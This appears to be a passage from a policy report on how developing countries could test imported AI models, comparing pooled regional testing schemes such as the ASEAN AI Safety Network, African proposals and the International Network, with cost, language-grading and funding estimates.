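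If a closed developer leaves a small country, users there can switch to open-weight models. This gives the country a stronger bargaining position, since the developer's departure would set it back by months rather than leave it without AI. But users who switched could end up with weaker safeguards, so a strict rule for closed models could make people less safe if nobody enforced an equivalent rule for local products built on open ones.

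A government is less likely to lose access to a product if it asks for evidence that already exists. Anthropic, for example, must already have the Chichewa score that went into the 42-language average it published for Claude Fable 5.1, and could send it to Malawi with almost no effort. A government does better to demand new tests from the local supplier, which wants the contract and cannot easily move to another country.

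Foreign governments may also object. The EU's AI Act led to threats of tariffs and other trade measures, and Dias expects that similar laws in developing countries could provoke an equally strong response. A country that depends on foreign aid would find such pressure much harder to resist than the EU would. The US testing centre's official tasks already include guarding against foreign rules it considers burdensome to American technology. Conditions on a ministry's own purchases, or on how local hospitals use AI, would probably attract less opposition than requiring a licence for every American model, because they apply to domestic organisations and can treat all foreign suppliers alike.

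Even a company that accepts the conditions may do no more than complete the paperwork. When a provider in Vietnam declares its system's risk level, the planned national portal will automatically issue an identification code and a confirmation. The code shows only that the provider submitted a form, but a customer could easily mistake it for approval. In May 2026, VCI Legal found it unclear which organisations were licensed to assess high-risk systems. As of early June, the portal had not opened.

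Vietnam's law allows random inspections of medium-risk systems, and a government without a laboratory could use the same idea. Suppose a supplier submits 100 test conversations in Chichewa and claims its chatbot handled all of them safely. Nurses could pick ten at random and repeat them. If the chatbot fails 20% of the time, they have about an 89% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>). If it fails 3% of the time, the chance is only about 26%. A check this small can expose a gross exaggeration but could easily miss a rarer fault.

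## Regional institutes and shared testing

A country that cannot afford its own testing laboratory could share one with its neighbours. Southeast Asian governments agreed in October 2025 to create a regional AI safety network, and researchers have proposed similar bodies for Africa. The members of the International Network, most of them rich, already run joint tests. As of early December 2026, however, there was no public record of a regional body in Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America testing a frontier model.

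### What pooling saves

In pooled evaluation, several countries share the cost, staff or results of testing. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average institute's budget at roughly $10 million a year. At that rate, separate institutes for the African Union's 55 members would cost about $550 million a year, which is close to the most that funders spend each year on all AI for development, by the same researchers' estimate. One shared institute with three times the average budget would cost $30 million a year, or about $545,000 per member if split equally.

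The actual saving would be less than $520 million, because most of those 55 institutes would never have existed. Segun and colleagues found few African states doing any concrete work on AI safety. Without a shared institute, Malawi would realistically have none. The $10 million average is also only a rough guide to African costs, because salaries in Lilongwe are lower than in London.

Some of the work needs doing only once for all members, and some doesn't get any cheaper when countries share it.

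| Work | What a shared institute could do | What each country would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for hacking or help with weapons | Test once for all members | A cybersecurity agency that can act on a warning |
| Computers, software and engineers | Keep one set | Very little |
| Safeguards in a language | Test once per language | Speakers of languages found only there |
| A clinic or benefits product | Supply a method and train testers | Staff who know the local rules and records |
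| Response to a bad result | Advise | A law or contract that lets officials act |

The work of testing models in different languages grows with the number of languages, even when countries share it. Suppose the institute tests each new model with 700 prompts per language, about as many as the first joint exercise used in English. If three speakers of the language each spend three minutes on every answer, grading takes 105 hours per language (700 × 3 × 3 ÷ 60). Segun and colleagues want tests in at least 25 African languages. Grading answers in 25 languages would take 2,625 hours per model, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Ten new models a year would require 15 full-time graders.

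A shared institute could afford 15 graders. But Africa has at least 1,500 languages, and testing each model in all of them would take about 90 years of full-time work. The institute would have to choose which languages to cover, and models would not be tested in the smaller ones.

Pooling saves money when countries share a language. One set of Kiswahili tests could serve Kenya and Tanzania, and one in Hausa could serve Nigeria and Niger. These shared tests wouldn't show whether an AI benefits assistant knows each country's rules.

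Countries also can't pool the power to act on a test result unless they give some authority to the shared body. East African medicines regulators kept their authority, so drugs that had passed a joint assessment could still be held up at the national stage.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has 11 members, has gone further than any other group of importing countries. It announced its AI Safety Network, ASEAN AI SAFE, in a declaration at its Kuala Lumpur summit on October 26, 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia chaired ASEAN that year and had led feasibility studies and consultations with the other members, according to Gonzalez in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*. One of the organisers hoped the network would give the region a "better voice on the global stage".

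Participation in ASEAN's AI Safety Network is voluntary, and its decisions will not bind members. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging work across disciplines and helping governments develop safeguards. The network is also meant to support two existing groups of ASEAN officials and to work with universities, companies and civil society. The list doesn't include testing models. The network could still organise tests, but its members would have to agree to it.

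The leaders also postponed the decision on funding. They asked their digital ministers to work out a "sustainable funding model" and told Malaysia to prepare a formal proposal. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) describes plans for a secretariat to run the network and a Governing Council of senior officials to set its direction. According to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026), the ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur but gave no budget.

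The network is behind schedule. In December 2025, the Business Council expected the headquarters to open early in 2026. In July, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), said in *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* that the network would be formally established "within this year". As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that it had opened or tested a model.

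Its host, Malaysia, is also still building the expertise it would need. The country's digital minister told parliament on November 24 that the government was developing a national AI safety institute to research, test and assess risks, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). For now, the region's most experienced government testers are in Singapore, which led the first joint exercise and half of the second.

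In its May summit statement, ASEAN (2026) welcomed the region's first shared high-performance computing facility, which is open to all members and delivers 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 million billion calculations a second. How much AI testing that allows depends on the precision at which the speed was measured. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, delivers about one petaflop at the precision typical of AI models, but only about 0.07 at the precision scientists use for simulations. The facility could therefore equal about four of these chips or more than 60. By Dias's estimate of what testing requires, even four might be enough to test one open-weight model at a time. But the facility also serves health research and scientific simulations, so testers would have to compete for time on it.

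Languages would be a sensible place for the network to start. Malay was the only Southeast Asian language in the first joint exercise, and the second had none, so Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Burmese and Khmer were not tested in either. Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027 and plans to invest in shared language models and governance toolkits (Baharudin, June 2026, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*). Such a toolkit could easily include test prompts checked by native speakers. But Singapore's stated priority for the year is to get more small businesses using AI.

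### Proposals for Africa

Africa has proposals but no regional network yet. In 2025, Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 languages, and a yearly forum on AI safety and security at African Union level. Their plan also calls for a policy focus on the human rights of vulnerable people and better public understanding of AI.

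*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposes starting smaller, with a temporary group of African experts. The group would be convened by the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, launched in April 2025. It would advise the Council and speak for the region abroad. The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check whether models in use meet safety standards. As countries built up their own teams, the task force would gradually become a forum where they exchange methods.

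The argument for this order is speed. Published recommendations allow 12 to 24 months or more for building national AI governance, and Wiaterek and colleagues think a regional group could begin sooner by using experts who already work at places such as the ILINA Program in Kenya or the Wits MIND Institute in South Africa. A small team inside an existing research centre could probably run a first test within months. However, the Council may be the wrong body to oversee a task force that might find a popular product unsafe. The Council's purpose is to develop Africa's AI industry, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid positions that involve heavy regulation.

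Orembo wants an institute that operates through the African Union and builds on the Union's data policy framework and continental AI strategy. Civil society groups would have a formal role because they often hear about harm before officials do. They could help identify the problems Orembo worries about most, such as a credit system that turns away informal traders, which engineers at a central laboratory would be unlikely to notice.

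| | Segun and colleagues | Wiaterek and colleagues | Orembo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2025 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
| Host | A new African institute | Africa AI Council, with a research centre | African Union |
| Main tasks | Early warning, tests in 25+ languages | Advice, then checks on models in use | Evidence on harms in African settings |
| Funding | None named in the plan's summary | None named in the main text | None named |
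| Access to models | Not covered in the plan's summary | Not covered in the main text | Not covered |

The proposals support creating an African institute and differ mostly on who should run it. A donor or developer who wants to work with a single institute therefore has three possible partners and no reason yet to choose one. Orembo was still calling for an institute more than a year after the Brookings Institution published the Wiaterek proposal, which suggests that the idea still lacks a government or funder willing to go first.

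Segun and colleagues warn that limited computing power makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, but a shared institute could rent the computing power it lacks.

### Latin America and the Caribbean

No country in Latin America or the Caribbean belongs to the International Network, and the region appears to have no shared testing body or firm plan for one. The Inter-American Development Bank's internal tool for screening AI projects is probably the nearest equivalent, but it covers only projects proposed for bank funding.

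A Latin American institute would save more on language testing than an African one, since tests in Spanish and Portuguese would reach most of the region's people. Bonás and colleagues have already tested 30 models in both languages. The institute would still need speakers of Quechua, Guarani and Haitian Creole. Small Caribbean states would gain most from joining, because a country of 100,000 people will never employ its own team of testers.

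### The International Network and Kenya

The International Network is the only one of these schemes with a record of joint testing. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

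In mid-2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They wrote it for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and non-profits that test models. It explains how to define a test's purpose and choose benchmarks to match, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, keep logs and find errors. Anyone who hires an auditor, including a ministry in a country outside the network, could require the auditor to follow it.

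France's institute published separate advice on testing with little money, which is even more useful to a small institute. It recommends that testers first ask what decision the test will inform, then start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. A small institute could apply this to languages by starting with 30 prompts in each. If a model fails on 10% of a certain kind of request, 30 prompts of that kind have about a 96% chance of exposing at least one failure (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>). With three graders each spending three minutes on an answer, 30 prompts take four and a half hours of grading per language, compared with 105 hours for the full 700. The institute could screen 25 languages in under three weeks of one person's time, then run the full test only in those where the model failed.

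Kenya has been involved in the network since its launch in November 2024, where Philip Thigo, its special envoy for technology, represented it. Segun and colleagues found in 2025 that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, so Kenya joined without one.

Through membership, Kenya's testers gained experience with a shared method, and developers and foreign institutes gained Kiswahili test material that didn't exist before. Kiswahili was the only language of African origin in either joint exercise.

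There is no public evidence that membership has given Kenya early access to a model. Orembo calls Kenya's membership and its regulatory sandbox encouraging first steps, but thinks the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier models and contribute its own benchmarks.

Kenya alone also can't represent all of Africa. It had been in the network for six months when Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in May 2025 of Africa's "exclusion" from the network's discussions. Strictly speaking they were wrong, but someone in Dakar might understandably feel excluded. Kenya has no duty to pass on what it learns, and a Kenyan grader cannot judge answers in Wolof. A regional institute with its own seat could share what it learns with other African countries and judge answers in languages such as Wolof.

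### The United Nations and the Global South network

The United Nations includes nearly every country but has no laboratory. Governments held the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres argued there that when countries agree on how to test AI and measure its risks, safety spreads with the technology. Orembo objects that countries haven't agreed on what safety is. The safety session dealt mainly with making national rules compatible. A delegate from Pakistan complained that a small group of countries and companies writes the standards, and Costa Rica's science minister pointed out that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure.

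If Kenya and Britain measured refusals of harmful requests the same way, each could use the other's results, which would be useful even if they disagreed about everything else. But a shared method for measuring refusals won't lead anyone to measure who is wrongly denied a loan. Compatible rules let more countries use existing tests, and importing countries also need tests that don't exist yet.

In September, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN framework with common rules, common testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). On November 23, Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very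 short for a treaty. It could be long enough for a voluntary framework, but importing countries would then still depend on goodwill, as they do now.

WHO's prequalification of medicines is a precedent for testing by the UN itself. Manufacturers cooperate partly because UN agencies buy what WHO approves. UN agencies could likewise refuse to buy an AI product for health or education unless its supplier had submitted it for independent testing. This would need agreement among those agencies, which is much easier to get than agreement between the United States and China.

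The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in February 2026, could give countries outside the International Network another way to work together. Importing countries can share test questions, graders and reports of products that failed, but not early access to frontier models, since none of them has it.

### Early access and confidential findings

Any shared institute has to get access to the models, keep dangerous findings secret, keep its members working together and pay its staff year after year. None of the schemes has solved all four problems.

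| Scheme | Early access to models | Secure handling of findings | Agreement among members | Lasting money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN network | None announced | No published rules | Leaders and ministers endorsed it, but it is voluntary | Left to ministers, no public budget |
| African Union institute (Orembo) | No route proposed | No rules proposed | No decision to create it | No source named |
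| International Network | Some members, through their own deals | Each member decides what to share | Shared guidance, no binding decisions | Members fund their own institutes |
| UN framework | None | Not yet designed | Guterres wants one by late 2027 | Not yet decided |

A regional bloc has more bargaining power than any of its members. ASEAN has nearly 700 million people and Laos fewer than eight million, so a developer could ignore a request from Laos but would think harder about one from all 11 member governments. This works only if the governments are willing to act when the developer refuses, which a voluntary network can't guarantee. Even if the developer agrees, the US government might still block access. The White House interrupted even Britain's access in September 2026, and a regional institute with closer ties to China would be an easier target.

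Southeast Asian testers could also gain access to models through Australia. Its government plans to introduce AI safety standards in parliament in early 2027 that would require companies to allow independent evaluations of their models, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). In November it also offered ASEAN a digital cooperation package that includes work on AI safety standards. If the law passes, Australian testers may have a legal right to evaluate models, and Southeast Asian testers could benefit from it, for instance by supplying the Thai and Vietnamese parts of an Australian test.

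For most of what a regional institute would add, speed matters more than early access. If an institute had its prompts and graders ready and started on the day Claude Fable 5.1 went on sale, it could have published results in Khmer after two weeks, more than seven weeks before Anthropic replaced the model. If it had taken nine weeks, the results would have been almost out of date when they were published.

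Confidential findings get harder to protect as more governments see them. If a shared institute found a prompt that reliably made a model help with a nerve agent, sending that prompt to 55 governments would be reckless, and a developer that expected this would refuse to cooperate. The Canadian institute recommends publishing a test's aim and method but withholding dangerous details. A shared institute could likewise warn all its members about a flaw but let only a small team see the prompt.

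ASEAN launched a regional computer emergency response team in Singapore in October 2024, and its members are setting up a system to share information about cyber threats through it. Warnings about a model's hacking abilities could go through the same channel, since mostly the same people need both.

### Who decides and who pays

Members have to agree on what counts as a harmful answer before they can test for it. This should be fairly easy for weapons, fraud and self-harm, but it won't be for politics. Insulting the king is a crime in Thailand, so a Thai official might want a chatbot to refuse to write what a Filipino official would consider ordinary criticism. A government could also use a shared test to press developers into censoring its opponents. The safest arrangement is probably a common set of questions covering the harms all members recognise, with each country free to add its own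 questions under its own name.

The host can also dominate in less obvious ways. Malaysia led the work on the declaration, will house the secretariat and is building its own national institute at the same time. If the two share staff, Malay could easily get tested first and most often, without anyone intending it. ASEAN's chair rotates every year, which gives other members a turn at setting priorities, but a secretariat that stays in one city will usually know more than each new chair. A rule that every member gets at least one language tested each year would protect smaller countries better than a seat on the council. It would also add little work, since a light test takes only a few hours of grading.

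The declaration and the African proposals leave funding less settled than any other issue. At $10 million a year, an ASEAN institute would cost its members about $900,000 each if they paid equal shares. Singapore could easily afford that, but Laos or Timor-Leste might find it harder, so richer members would probably have to pay more and would expect more say in return. Otherwise, the institute would need a donor. A three-year grant could pay for a good first round of tests, but trained graders and engineers would leave when it ended, and the test questions would soon be out of date.

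Outside powers are already taking an interest. At the November 2026 summit in Manila, Australia's prime minister gave few details of how Australia's package for ASEAN would be funded. Malaysia called for closer cooperation between ASEAN and China on AI safeguards the same day, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). ASEAN had earlier proposed to work with Japan on safe AI through the new network. An institute funded by China or the United States might hesitate to publish bad results about that country's developers, such as DeepSeek or OpenAI.

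Having several rival donors gives the institute some protection, because it could lose one and survive. Members could also cap any one donor's share at, say, 20% and write a right to publish into every grant. But these rules would matter less than a core budget from the members. With even $3 million a year of its own, the institute could keep its graders and test questions when a donor left.

Developers would also be a tempting source of money. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, warned in November that global technology corporations must not dictate how AI is governed, according to The Star's *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (2026). A shared institute has little reason to take developers' money for testing released models. Based on Dias's estimate of query fees, it could test ten models a year for less than the cost of one or two engineers. Relying on developers for early access is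 a greater threat to its independence, because a developer can withdraw that access after an unflattering report.

### Whether shared testing would duplicate existing work

Southeast Asia could soon have Singapore's institute, Malaysia's new one and the ASEAN network, while Singapore also tests through the International Network. Developers could face the same tests several times, and scarce engineers could spend their time in meetings.

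The objection that regional testing duplicates existing work holds for hacking and weapons, where a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur would do better to read the British report and arrange to receive warnings. It is much weaker for languages and local products, because so little of that testing exists.

Some tests may also be worth repeating. Only one person graded the Telugu answers in the first exercise, so a second team could repeat part of that test to find out how much of the disagreement with the judge model came from the model and how much from the grader. A shared institute could set aside a tenth of its grading hours for such checks and use the rest for languages that nobody has tested.
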